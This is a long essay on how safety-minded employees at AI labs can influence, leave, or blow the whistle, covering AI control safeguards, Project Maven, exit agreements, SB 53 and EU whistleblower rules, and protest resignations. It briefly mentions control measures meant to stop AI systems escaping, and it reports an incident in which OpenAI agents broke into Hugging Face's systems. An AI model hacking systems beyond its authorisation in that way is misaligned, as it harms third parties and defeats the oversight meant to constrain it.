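The Thiokol engineers asked for a delay that would have cost their employer money. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) considers what insiders could achieve if they asked for almost nothing. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies AI control, or safeguards meant to work even if an AI system tries to get around them. He imagines a rushed company where only ten employees take seriously the danger that its own AI systems will turn against it. The ten have little influence, but the company, like many start-ups, lets people build things without much permission. Their jobs are safe as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them.

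Their safeguards would have to need few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. The safeguards must also barely affect anyone else's work, because colleagues would remove anything that slowed them down. They can be complicated as long as only the team has to deal with the complications. With these safeguards, the ten could collect evidence of danger that might win over their colleagues, work towards a model that people could more safely trust with further research, or make it harder for an AI system to escape. Outsiders could help by developing techniques in advance that a small, busy team could install.

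Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk from such a company substantially. He usually advises staff at a company with very few safety people not to leave, though this depends on their skills. He doesn't apply this to Anthropic, where one more person adds much less because many others would try to put reasonable safeguards in place. In the formula, *v* and *s* are largest for the first few worried people in a lab and shrink as more arrive.

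Commenters criticized the assumption that useful safeguards can work without imposing on anyone else. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought almost no such safeguards exist, since even asking colleagues for information takes up their time. This commenter partly excepted monitoring that reviews a model's internal use afterwards instead of interrupting it. The commenter also disputed the 3%, because ten people out of a thousand are 1% of the staff, and a company that thinks little of their work would probably give them less than a proportional share, perhaps 0.3%. The commenter still thought 0.3% was enough for useful safety work.

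Other objections concern how the company might respond. It could keep information within separate teams, move its most important project to a small, trusted group, or block research that produced embarrassing evidence. It could also stop hiring people who worry about such dangers, seeing them as troublemakers. Shlegeris accepts that some of the ten would need political skill that is unusual among safety researchers, so ten people picked at random might achieve little.

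Neither Shlegeris nor his critics describe a company where this has happened, so the argument rests on a hypothetical scenario. It is most convincing for engineers who can build and maintain a safeguard themselves, and less so for people who mainly write critical memos. People who can ask only for small concessions also can't ask the lab to postpone a model, and many worried researchers think safety requires that delay.

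### Project Maven and the next contractor

In 2018 Google's staff asked the company to give up valuable military work, and it agreed. Google had signed a contract in September 2017 to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter in April asking the chief executive to end the work because Google "should not be in the business of war". The count later passed 4,600, and at least 13 employees resigned, according to Firstpost. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

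The employees had no veto, but they had enough leverage to decide the case. Executives had defended the project as non-offensive work that would save lives, and Greene saw government customers as a large market for her division. Still, Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. A few resignations had shown that some signatories were serious, and several thousand unhappy engineers could presumably cost Google more than one contract was worth.

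The concession was narrow. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended, and it had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts, according to The Intercept (2018). Soon afterwards it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, but it removed that prohibition in February 2025.

The Pentagon found other contractors, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main one. American forces used its Maven system to help strike targets in the 2026 war on Iran. The protests kept Google out of military targeting for several years, but they didn't keep AI out of it, because another company was willing to do the work. They may have delayed the system, but nobody can say how quickly it would have developed with Google's engineers.

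A researcher who persuades her lab to drop a dangerous AI project lowers the risk only to the extent that other labs can't or won't take it up. But if she persuades it to adopt a safeguard, that protects the public from the lab's own models whatever its rivals do.

### When Google accepted a threat to leave

In 2020, two years after the Maven protest, Google lost a well-known critic, Timnit Gebru, in a dispute over a research paper. Gebru co-led the company's AI ethics team. She and several colleagues had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the costs and biases of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked to know, among other things, who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google refused her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave.

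In early December Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. It cited an email she had sent to a group of colleagues criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities. Gebru says that Google fired her.

Timnit Gebru had inside knowledge, a strong reputation and many allies, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. But her managers controlled whether Google approved her paper, and they evidently preferred losing her to meeting her conditions. Her threat to leave gave them a way to end the argument. Google dismissed her team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021. The paper appeared the next month, so Google failed to suppress the criticism, but the team had lost the two people best placed to raise it from inside.

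Gebru was mostly concerned about harms that language models were already causing, and she has little sympathy for talk of human extinction. But researchers who fear a catastrophe have the same bargaining problem. A lab's managers may be least sorry to lose the researchers who have the most objections to the lab's main product.

### A counter-offer that Google did not take up

In 2026 Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop another military contract. Turner recounts in Transformer that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "all lawful use" of their models, which meant giving up restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar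 to those Google was considering.

Turner did much of what a theory of voice would recommend. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and an oversight system, and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. In *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* he explains how he tried to make the proposal easy to accept. Google's cloud division, which sells to the government, would have held two of the seven seats on a review body that could delay a deal by at most ten days. He even added minor provisions for the other side to strike out, so that the important ones would survive negotiation.

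Turner also sought support from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and then wrote to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time. According to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Hassabis told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff, who did not act on it before Google signed the deal. Turner then resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind that autumn over its military contracts.

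This is Turner's version, and Google's managers might tell it differently. They may have judged that the Pentagon would reject his terms, an objection he anticipates. They could see what had happened to Anthropic and knew that several competitors had already agreed. In 2018, Google's most obvious problem was its own staff's anger. Even a well-designed alternative could not make up for the fact that, by 2026, the company also had to fear the government's anger, and that the Pentagon would have had enough suppliers without Google.

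### The effectiveness trap

In an appendix to his essay, Turner considers the possible defence that his senior colleagues were saving their political capital. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, had watched American officials reason this way about the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asks what became of the doubters inside the government.

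He answers that many of them fell into an "effectiveness" trap. Officials' most valuable possession was a reputation for being effective, a mixture of training, style and connections. To protect it, they gave way on the issue at hand so that people would listen to them on the next one, and then applied the same reasoning to that issue. Even famous men whose careers were secure stayed silent for fear of losing their connection with power. Few resigned in protest, partly because an American official who quits has no seat in a parliament from which to keep arguing.

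Saving one's influence for later is sometimes the right choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher can make only one serious objection. Objecting now has a 10% chance of stopping a release, and she expects that objecting to a later one instead would have a 20% chance. To make the later objection, she must still work there, hear about the release in time, recognise it as the moment to act and then speak. If each of these has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that waiting stops the later release is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 20%, or about 4.8%. She should speak now unless the later release is more than twice as dangerous.

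A later decision may well matter more than the current one, since models grow more powerful. The trap is that a researcher can decide every time to stay silent and save her influence for the next decision, and so never object. She is also likely to overestimate her willingness to speak up later, because each silence makes the next easier.

Speaking up regularly doesn't guarantee influence either. Thomson describes how the government domesticated its dissenters. His superior at the White House called him "my favorite dove", and he admits he enjoyed the acceptance. George Ball, a senior State Department official who opposed the war, became the government's official devil's advocate. His colleagues invited him to make his case before each escalation. Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, the others felt they had listened, and the escalation went ahead.

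The government also put its doubters to work on public relations because they were good at soothing other doubters. One colleague whom Thomson admired spent three-quarters of his workdays answering critics and meeting delegations. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. A safety researcher who reassures visitors about her lab is in an uncomfortably similar position, though explaining real safeguards to the public is also part of an honest job.

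Thomson concedes that things might have gotten worse faster if Ball had stayed silent or left earlier. His essay is one participant's testimony, written during the war, and can't establish what Ball's resignation would have done. But it suggests a better test than whether managers are polite to a critic. A researcher can ask which decisions in the past year would have gone differently without her. The same question applies to the Anthropic staff who publicly agreed with Coxon, since a company may tolerate such statements either because it takes them seriously or because they do it little harm.

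Some researchers at other labs accept tighter limits on what they say in public. They expect that an employee who called the whole race reckless in interviews would lose permission to give them, and they think an internal memo is more likely to change minds. Their critics reply that politicians then hear calm, hopeful scientists and conclude that the danger is under control. The memo may be the better way to influence the lab, but a researcher who chooses it should count the false impression she leaves with outsiders as a harm.

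### Money, friends and self-deception

The trap is hard for a researcher to notice because she has other reasons to stay. The most obvious is unvested shares. The lab may also give her most of her friends, interesting problems, and status that she would lose the day she left. These can keep her there without any dishonesty on her part, by repeatedly making the arguments for staying seem slightly more convincing than they otherwise would.

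People who warn against lab jobs add that employees tend to overestimate their influence on colleagues and underestimate their colleagues' influence on them. If everyone in a company thinks she changes her colleagues more than they change her, most of them must be wrong, because any influence one employee has is influence another receives. A worried newcomer among hundreds of confident engineers will probably be influenced by them more than she influences them. The argument applies less to a senior scientist whose opinions set the direction of a team.

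Thomson saw that he had deceived himself. For months he and other doubters told themselves that peace talks were about six months away, because the war couldn't go on. He also noticed that officials gained a larger stake in the policy with each decision they took part in. Early on, they could change their minds fairly easily, but later they would have to repudiate a whole chain of their own decisions. A researcher who has helped to release five models and then concludes that the sixth is too dangerous has to wonder whether the first five were too dangerous as well.

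### Red lines written in advance

The usual remedy is for her to decide early, before she has a reason to avoid the question, what would make her leave. She writes down red lines, which are events that would make her resign, and perhaps yellow lines, which would make her seriously reconsider staying. She can give the list to a friend outside the lab and agree on a date to review it together. She can also make it easier to act on the list. If she lives well below her salary and saves or gives away the rest, she can afford to go. If she keeps friends who don't work in AI, she won't lose everyone she knows by leaving, and those friends may notice changes in her that her colleagues miss because they have changed in the same way.

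These proposals are sensible, but they come from advisers and forum discussions, not from studies of people who tried them. The history of the shuttle gives one reason for doubt. After a seal failed on a flight in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, requiring the problem to be dealt with first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Lawrence Mulloy, the manager who had imposed the constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. Each safe landing made the damage to the seals seem more acceptable, a kind of drift that the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

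A researcher who sets her own red lines can easily waive them. A promise such as "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" is nearly useless, because she will judge recklessness by the standards of the people around her. A better promise names an event that somebody else could check, such as the release of a model without the safeguards that the lab's safety framework requires. The lab can rewrite that framework, as Google did with its 2018 principles in 2025, so she should tie her promise to the text as it stood on the day she made it.

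A public promise is harder to forget, but nothing forces the people who made it to keep it. In 2018 Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis later co-wrote the announcement that removed the weapons ban from Google's principles, and maintained that the principles hadn't changed. Turner argued that anyone who had signed the pledge and stayed after the Pentagon deal should explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit.

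Dean left in August 2026, in the same week that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). In a note added to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner credits Dean with honouring the pledge but acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's departure with the contract. If Dean did leave because of the contract, he has not said so publicly to his colleagues at Google.

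## Leaving quietly, and what contracts and laws let a leaver say

Nobody outside Google can tell whether Jeff Dean left over the Pentagon contract. Outsiders usually can't tell why a researcher resigned if she gives no public reason. Leaving quietly may still lower the risk, because the lab loses her labour, she can work wherever she likes, and she stays on good terms with her former colleagues.

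When a researcher leaves, the lab's loss of her labour is often the smaller part of the benefit. The invented capabilities researcher who scored −2.85 for staying removes only 0.85 units of risk by withdrawing her work, if the lab has a 90% chance of replacing her (4 − 0.9 × 3.5). The other 2 units come from what she does next, so her quiet resignation achieves very little if she retires or does the same work for another lab.

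Leaving on good terms matters most when a researcher's next job depends on the labs. An outside tester needs a lab's permission to examine a model before its release, and a lab is probably more willing to let in someone who hasn't denounced it in a newspaper. But if she stays quiet to keep that access, outsiders don't learn that an informed person found the lab unacceptable, and they can't tell her from a colleague who left because he was tired or had a better offer.

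### What Christiano and Brundage did next

Paul Christiano led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. He left in 2021 without a public quarrel and founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluations team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous abilities before their release in 2023, and later became a separate organisation, METR. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

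Christiano could probably have done his theoretical research at OpenAI, which also employs people to test its own models. But Anthropic would hardly have let an OpenAI employee examine an unreleased Claude, and a government needs testers who don't work for the company they are testing. His years at OpenAI presumably helped qualify him for both later roles, so his career is better evidence for leaving after a while than for never joining. Replaceability also matters outside the labs, because if the Commerce Department would otherwise have appointed someone nearly as good, his move made less difference than one might assume from his title.

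Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for much more capable AI, left in October 2024. He said publicly that he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the company, so his departure was only partly quiet. He later founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier labs. If he had argued for audits while at OpenAI, listeners would have had to wonder whether his employer had shaped the proposal.

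Both men found work that needed someone independent of the labs. A researcher whose best outside option is the same research with less computing power has a weaker case for leaving.

### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

On 17 May 2024, days after the safety leader Jan Leike resigned, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. According to her article, quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

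Departing OpenAI employees had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep any vested units (the company's form of equity), according to a separation letter. The release included a promise not to criticise the company, so employees had to agree to that promise to keep equity they had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

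Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first article. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published a separation letter signed by Kwon that stated the 60-day condition, according to excerpts collected by Hasnain. Vox also published incorporation documents that Altman had signed in April 2023.

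Altman may have signed those documents without reading them closely, but some former employees don't believe him. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that one of the twelve, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman in a declaration for the case of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices.

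When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have secured his vested equity in exchange for his right to explain why he left. Refusing put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Altman has said that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's units, but Kokotajlo couldn't be sure it wouldn't cancel his.

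OpenAI gave way within a week of Piper's article. On 23 May it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was also releasing a majority of them from their promises not to criticise it. On those terms Kokotajlo could keep his equity and speak freely. But the release did not cover everyone, and outsiders had no good way to identify those left out, because the original terms barred them from saying they were bound.

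### Why silence tells outsiders so little

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people leave a lab and 30 of them think it is dangerously reckless. If they are free to speak, 15 of those 30 speak out, leaving 85 silent leavers, of whom 15 are worried. An outsider who knows these proportions can take some comfort when someone leaves silently, because the chance that this person is worried is about 18%, down from 30%.

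Now suppose that they would lose their shares if they spoke, and only 3 of the 30 speak. Of the 97 who stay silent, 27 are worried, or about 28%. That is close to the 30% among all leavers, so silence is now almost useless as evidence. An outsider who doesn't know about the clause will still assume that 18% of the silent leavers are worried, and will be too confident in the lab. OpenAI's agreement made that mistake likely because it forbade people to mention the agreement itself.

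A ban on criticism also distorts what outsiders hear. Employees who leave happy can praise the lab while unhappy ones say nothing, so a collection of friendly farewell messages shows little about how many people had doubts. Removing the ban only partly fixes this, because a former employee who still owns shares or hopes to work with the lab again has other reasons to be polite.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

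On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former lab employees proposed a way to speak without these penalties. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), they argue that labs have information about AI's dangers that the public lacks, and that confidentiality agreements stop employees from sharing it with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws offer little help because they mostly protect reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories worried about involved nothing illegal.

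They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, provided that employees protect trade secrets.
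4. It won't retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company. The signatories accept that employees should first raise concerns through an adequate anonymous process where one exists, and should not reveal more than necessary. Where no such process exists, they want employees to be free to go straight to the public. A lab could reasonably worry that an employee will misjudge whether a process has failed, or reveal details that help someone misuse a model, but the principle would not protect employees if the lab alone decided whether its process was adequate.

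All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign openly. The anonymity is weak evidence of fear, because people withhold their names for many reasons, but it fits the signatories' statement that some of them expected retaliation.

The letter has no legal force, so an employee who relies on it has only the protections her own company has promised. OpenAI conceded much of the first principle in May 2024, before the letter appeared. California has since written part of the second into law.

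### What SB 53 protects in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and imposes extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that what an employee may safely report depends on her job.

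Any employee can report a violation of law, including a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a lab misleading the public about catastrophic risk, ignoring its own safety framework or failing to disclose a serious incident. Only a "covered employee" can also report a danger that breaks no law. The term means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and courts have yet to interpret that phrase. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The protection probably includes a lab's safety team, but a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not qualify. Contractors, who often test models for labs, generally don't qualify.

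A covered employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This term means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. LawAI worries that the threshold will discourage reports, since nobody can calculate the likely death toll of a new kind of accident.

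The employee can take such a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The text of the law published by FindLaw requires the company to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and to share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, though it may leave out any officer or director accused in the report. This gives a worried researcher a way past her managers that the Thiokol engineers lacked. LawAI warns, however, that a lab may be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, particularly if few people can use the channel.

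SB 53 also bars a lab from making or enforcing an agreement that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. That should stop a lab from using an agreement like OpenAI's to keep such an employee from going to the attorney general. The law doesn't expressly protect her if she goes to a newspaper, even when the danger is imminent. Its section on retaliation also refers to employees without mentioning former ones, so it's unclear how much it helps someone who has already resigned.

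Under SB 53, if a lab punishes a covered employee for a protected report, she has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This helps her because a lab can nearly always offer another reason. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and her co-authors note that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. SB 53's rule might not have helped her, because concerns about child safety don't obviously meet the law's threshold for catastrophe.

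The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation, which is 0.002% of $500 million. Damages and legal fees from an employee's lawsuit could cost far more. A judge can also order a lab to stop retaliating while a case continues.

### Where the California law has been tested

SB 53's first year exposed gaps in its coverage. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the incident, and that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, regards the narrower scope as a mistake. One reason may be that the law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

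The following autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three told NPR that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

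Korbak had been a contact for an outside group investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. These accounts come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article written with Amber Scorah and former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner. The three writers campaign for whistleblowers or have resigned in protest, so they aren't neutral, but they do report OpenAI's denial.

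The three say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required, and nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to settle the matter. The dispute exposes a gap in SB 53, which does not list independent evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report a danger. That matters to people who leave quietly and become evaluators, because they depend on insiders who are allowed to talk to them.

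The best-known allegation that a lab broke SB 53 came from an outside watchdog, the Midas Project, which said in September 2026 that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An OpenAI employee with reason to believe this could take evidence to the attorney general under the law's protection. No such report is public, though one could well exist.

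Devin Kim has tried to use California's whistleblower protections in a lawsuit against Musk's company xAI, but over events that happened before SB 53 took effect. Kim says that xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to its leaders, because he had pushed for safeguards on its chatbot, Grok. He sued in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI did not immediately comment.

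Kim argues in his complaint that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". That wording fits California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegality but not of danger alone, so Kim has to connect his fear about humanity's future to particular offences. A week before the suit became public, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had named him its president, so he continued to work on AI safety after losing his job at xAI.

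New York and Illinois have followed California with similar frameworks, according to Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*.

### The federal bills

No federal law specifically protects AI employees who report a danger that is still legal. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill introduced by Republican Chuck Grassley, would forbid employers to punish people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Employees could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, either inside the company or to the federal government. They would need to reasonably believe the danger was real, but would not have to show that it could kill 50 people.

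The bill would also stop companies from using advance agreements to force these disputes into private arbitration. This matters because outsiders may learn something about the lab from a public lawsuit, but may never hear of an arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley has cited restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill, and 22 organisations wrote to the responsible Senate committee in support.

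The committee received the bill on 15 May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no later action. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to protect contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and her co-authors thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, and noted that a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. If Congress passes none of these before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals.

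Another bill might help people who have already left. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes an October 2026 proposal to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at their current or former workplaces. The bill would apply to companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. It may do less for a researcher whose lab is acting dangerously but legally, since it covers disclosures of wrongdoing.

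### Reporting to the European Union

In November 2025, the European Commission opened its AI Act Whistleblower Tool, which lets people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. Employees, contractors and suppliers qualify, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Reports go to the Commission's AI Office through a secure inbox, where the sender can answer questions anonymously. The office aims to explain what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

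Legal protection against retaliation for these reports began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office started enforcing the act the same day (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Before then, a person who reported a breach of the act usually had to rely on confidentiality alone.

AIWI says the protection depends on having a contract governed by EU law. A researcher in San Francisco who knows that her lab has misled the AI Office can send the office the evidence, but European law probably won't protect her if the lab identifies and fires her. A colleague in Paris with a French contract is much better protected. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often people at frontier labs have used the channel.

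Article 15 of the EU's general whistleblower directive also protects a person who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time after a report, or if she has good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. This is close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter, but it applies only to breaches of EU law, not to every danger a researcher might fear.

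## Resigning in public

A researcher who is free to speak still has to convince people that she means what she says. Outsiders can't look inside the lab, and they know that former employees may have a grudge or a new employer to please. Resigning in public removes some of that doubt. It is a costly signal, an act that people believe because it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Few people would give up a very well-paid job to call a lab reckless if they thought the claim was false.

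### How far a resignation should change an outsider's mind

Suppose an outsider thinks a lab has a 10% chance of being reckless, and then a researcher resigns from it in protest. The outsider believes that 50% of reckless labs have such a resignation in a given year, and 10% of other labs do. Among 1,000 labs like this one, 100 would be reckless, and 50 of those would have a resignation, as would 90 of the other 900. Of the 140 labs with a resignation, 50 are reckless, so the outsider's estimate should rise from 10% to about 36%.

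Now suppose that 40% of careful labs also have a protest resignation. That adds 360 careful labs to the 50 reckless ones, so the estimate rises only to 12% (50 of 410). The resignation letter could be identical in both examples, so the outsider needs to know how much more often reckless labs lose people this way than careful labs do.

Real cases may look more like the second example, because frontier labs are large. Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees when it sold shares to the public. If each employee of a careful lab that size had a 1 in 10,000 chance of resigning in protest in a given year, the lab would have a 41% chance of at least one such resignation. If employees of a reckless lab were twice as likely to resign in protest, that lab's chance would be 65%. A single resignation would then raise the outsider's estimate that the lab is reckless from 10% to only 15%.

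Giving up money to resign makes the signal stronger because it deters people who don't mean what they say. In the first example, 10% of careful labs have a resignation. Suppose the leaver has a grudge or wants attention at 6% of careful labs, and is honestly mistaken about the lab at the other 4%. If leaving meant giving up a fortune, the first group would stay. Some sincere critics at reckless labs would stay too, so suppose the share of reckless labs with a resignation falls from 50% to 40%. The outsider's estimate of the chance that the lab is reckless then rises to 53%. But the sacrifice doesn't filter out honest mistakes, since people have given up a great deal for beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

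Senior researchers are less likely to be mistaken about a release decision if they attend the meetings where executives make it. Specific claims are more credible because other people can check them and a false one would embarrass the speaker. Confirmation by a colleague can help even more. If a current employee backs up the account in the first example, and such confirmation is three times as common at reckless labs as at other labs, the estimate rises from 36% to over 60%. But the colleague must know the facts independently, because repeating what the leaver told him adds no evidence.

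It is hard for one person to have all these advantages. A new recruit has the most unvested stock to give up but has seen the least, and by the time she has seen far more, most of her shares have probably vested.

### Why American officials seldom resigned in protest

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied the same choice among senior American officials who left office in the first seven decades of the twentieth century. Fewer than one in ten of those who resigned protested publicly when they left, and hardly any of the protesters held such high office again.

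British ministers who resigned in protest had much better careers afterwards than American officials who did. Anthony Eden resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 over Neville Chamberlain's approach to Mussolini, returned to the post by the end of 1940 and became prime minister in 1955. William Jennings Bryan, who resigned as US secretary of state in 1915 because he feared Woodrow Wilson was heading for war with Germany, never held office again. Unlike American officials, British ministers who resign usually still have a seat in the legislature, and their party may need them back.

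An American official's public protest is more convincing because it will probably end their career, but such protests are rare for the same reason. AI researchers are closer to the British ministers, because a protest is less likely to end their careers. Jan Leike publicly criticized OpenAI when he left in May 2024, and was working at Anthropic within weeks. Some employers may even count a protest resignation in a researcher's favor. That helps the researcher but makes the protest less convincing, since the only large loss outsiders can see is often unvested shares.

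### What earlier leavers claimed and what followed

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. He no longer thought that general AI was decades away, and he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Hinton was 75 and near the end of his career, which limited what he gave up by leaving. He also said that Google had behaved responsibly, so his departure was a warning about the technology from someone with an enormous reputation, and hardly evidence against the company. Later that month he and the heads of three frontier labs signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton probably made the worry more respectable, although OpenAI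 had released GPT-4 in March and many people were already alarmed.

Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team responsible for working out how to control superintelligent AI, wrote that at the company "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was senior and knew at first hand how OpenAI treated his team. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, resigned the same week with friendly words about the company. OpenAI disbanded the team and set up a board committee on safety that at first included its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its clearest concession that month was to release most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, after Kelsey Piper reported on its exit agreements. Leike's complaint was probably more important than the one about exit agreements, but it was much harder to turn into a demand that OpenAI could not evade.

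In February 2026 two AI researchers resigned within days of each other. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote in his letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI and bioweapons, and that he planned to study poetry, according to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a guest essay for The New York Times. Television news, including *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026), grouped the two as people who had been building safeguards and had walked away. But Sharma's warning was about the state of the world, and readers could not easily tell what Anthropic should do differently. Hitzig objected to a specific, publicly visible business decision, so her readers knew what she wanted OpenAI to stop, although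 the test had already begun.

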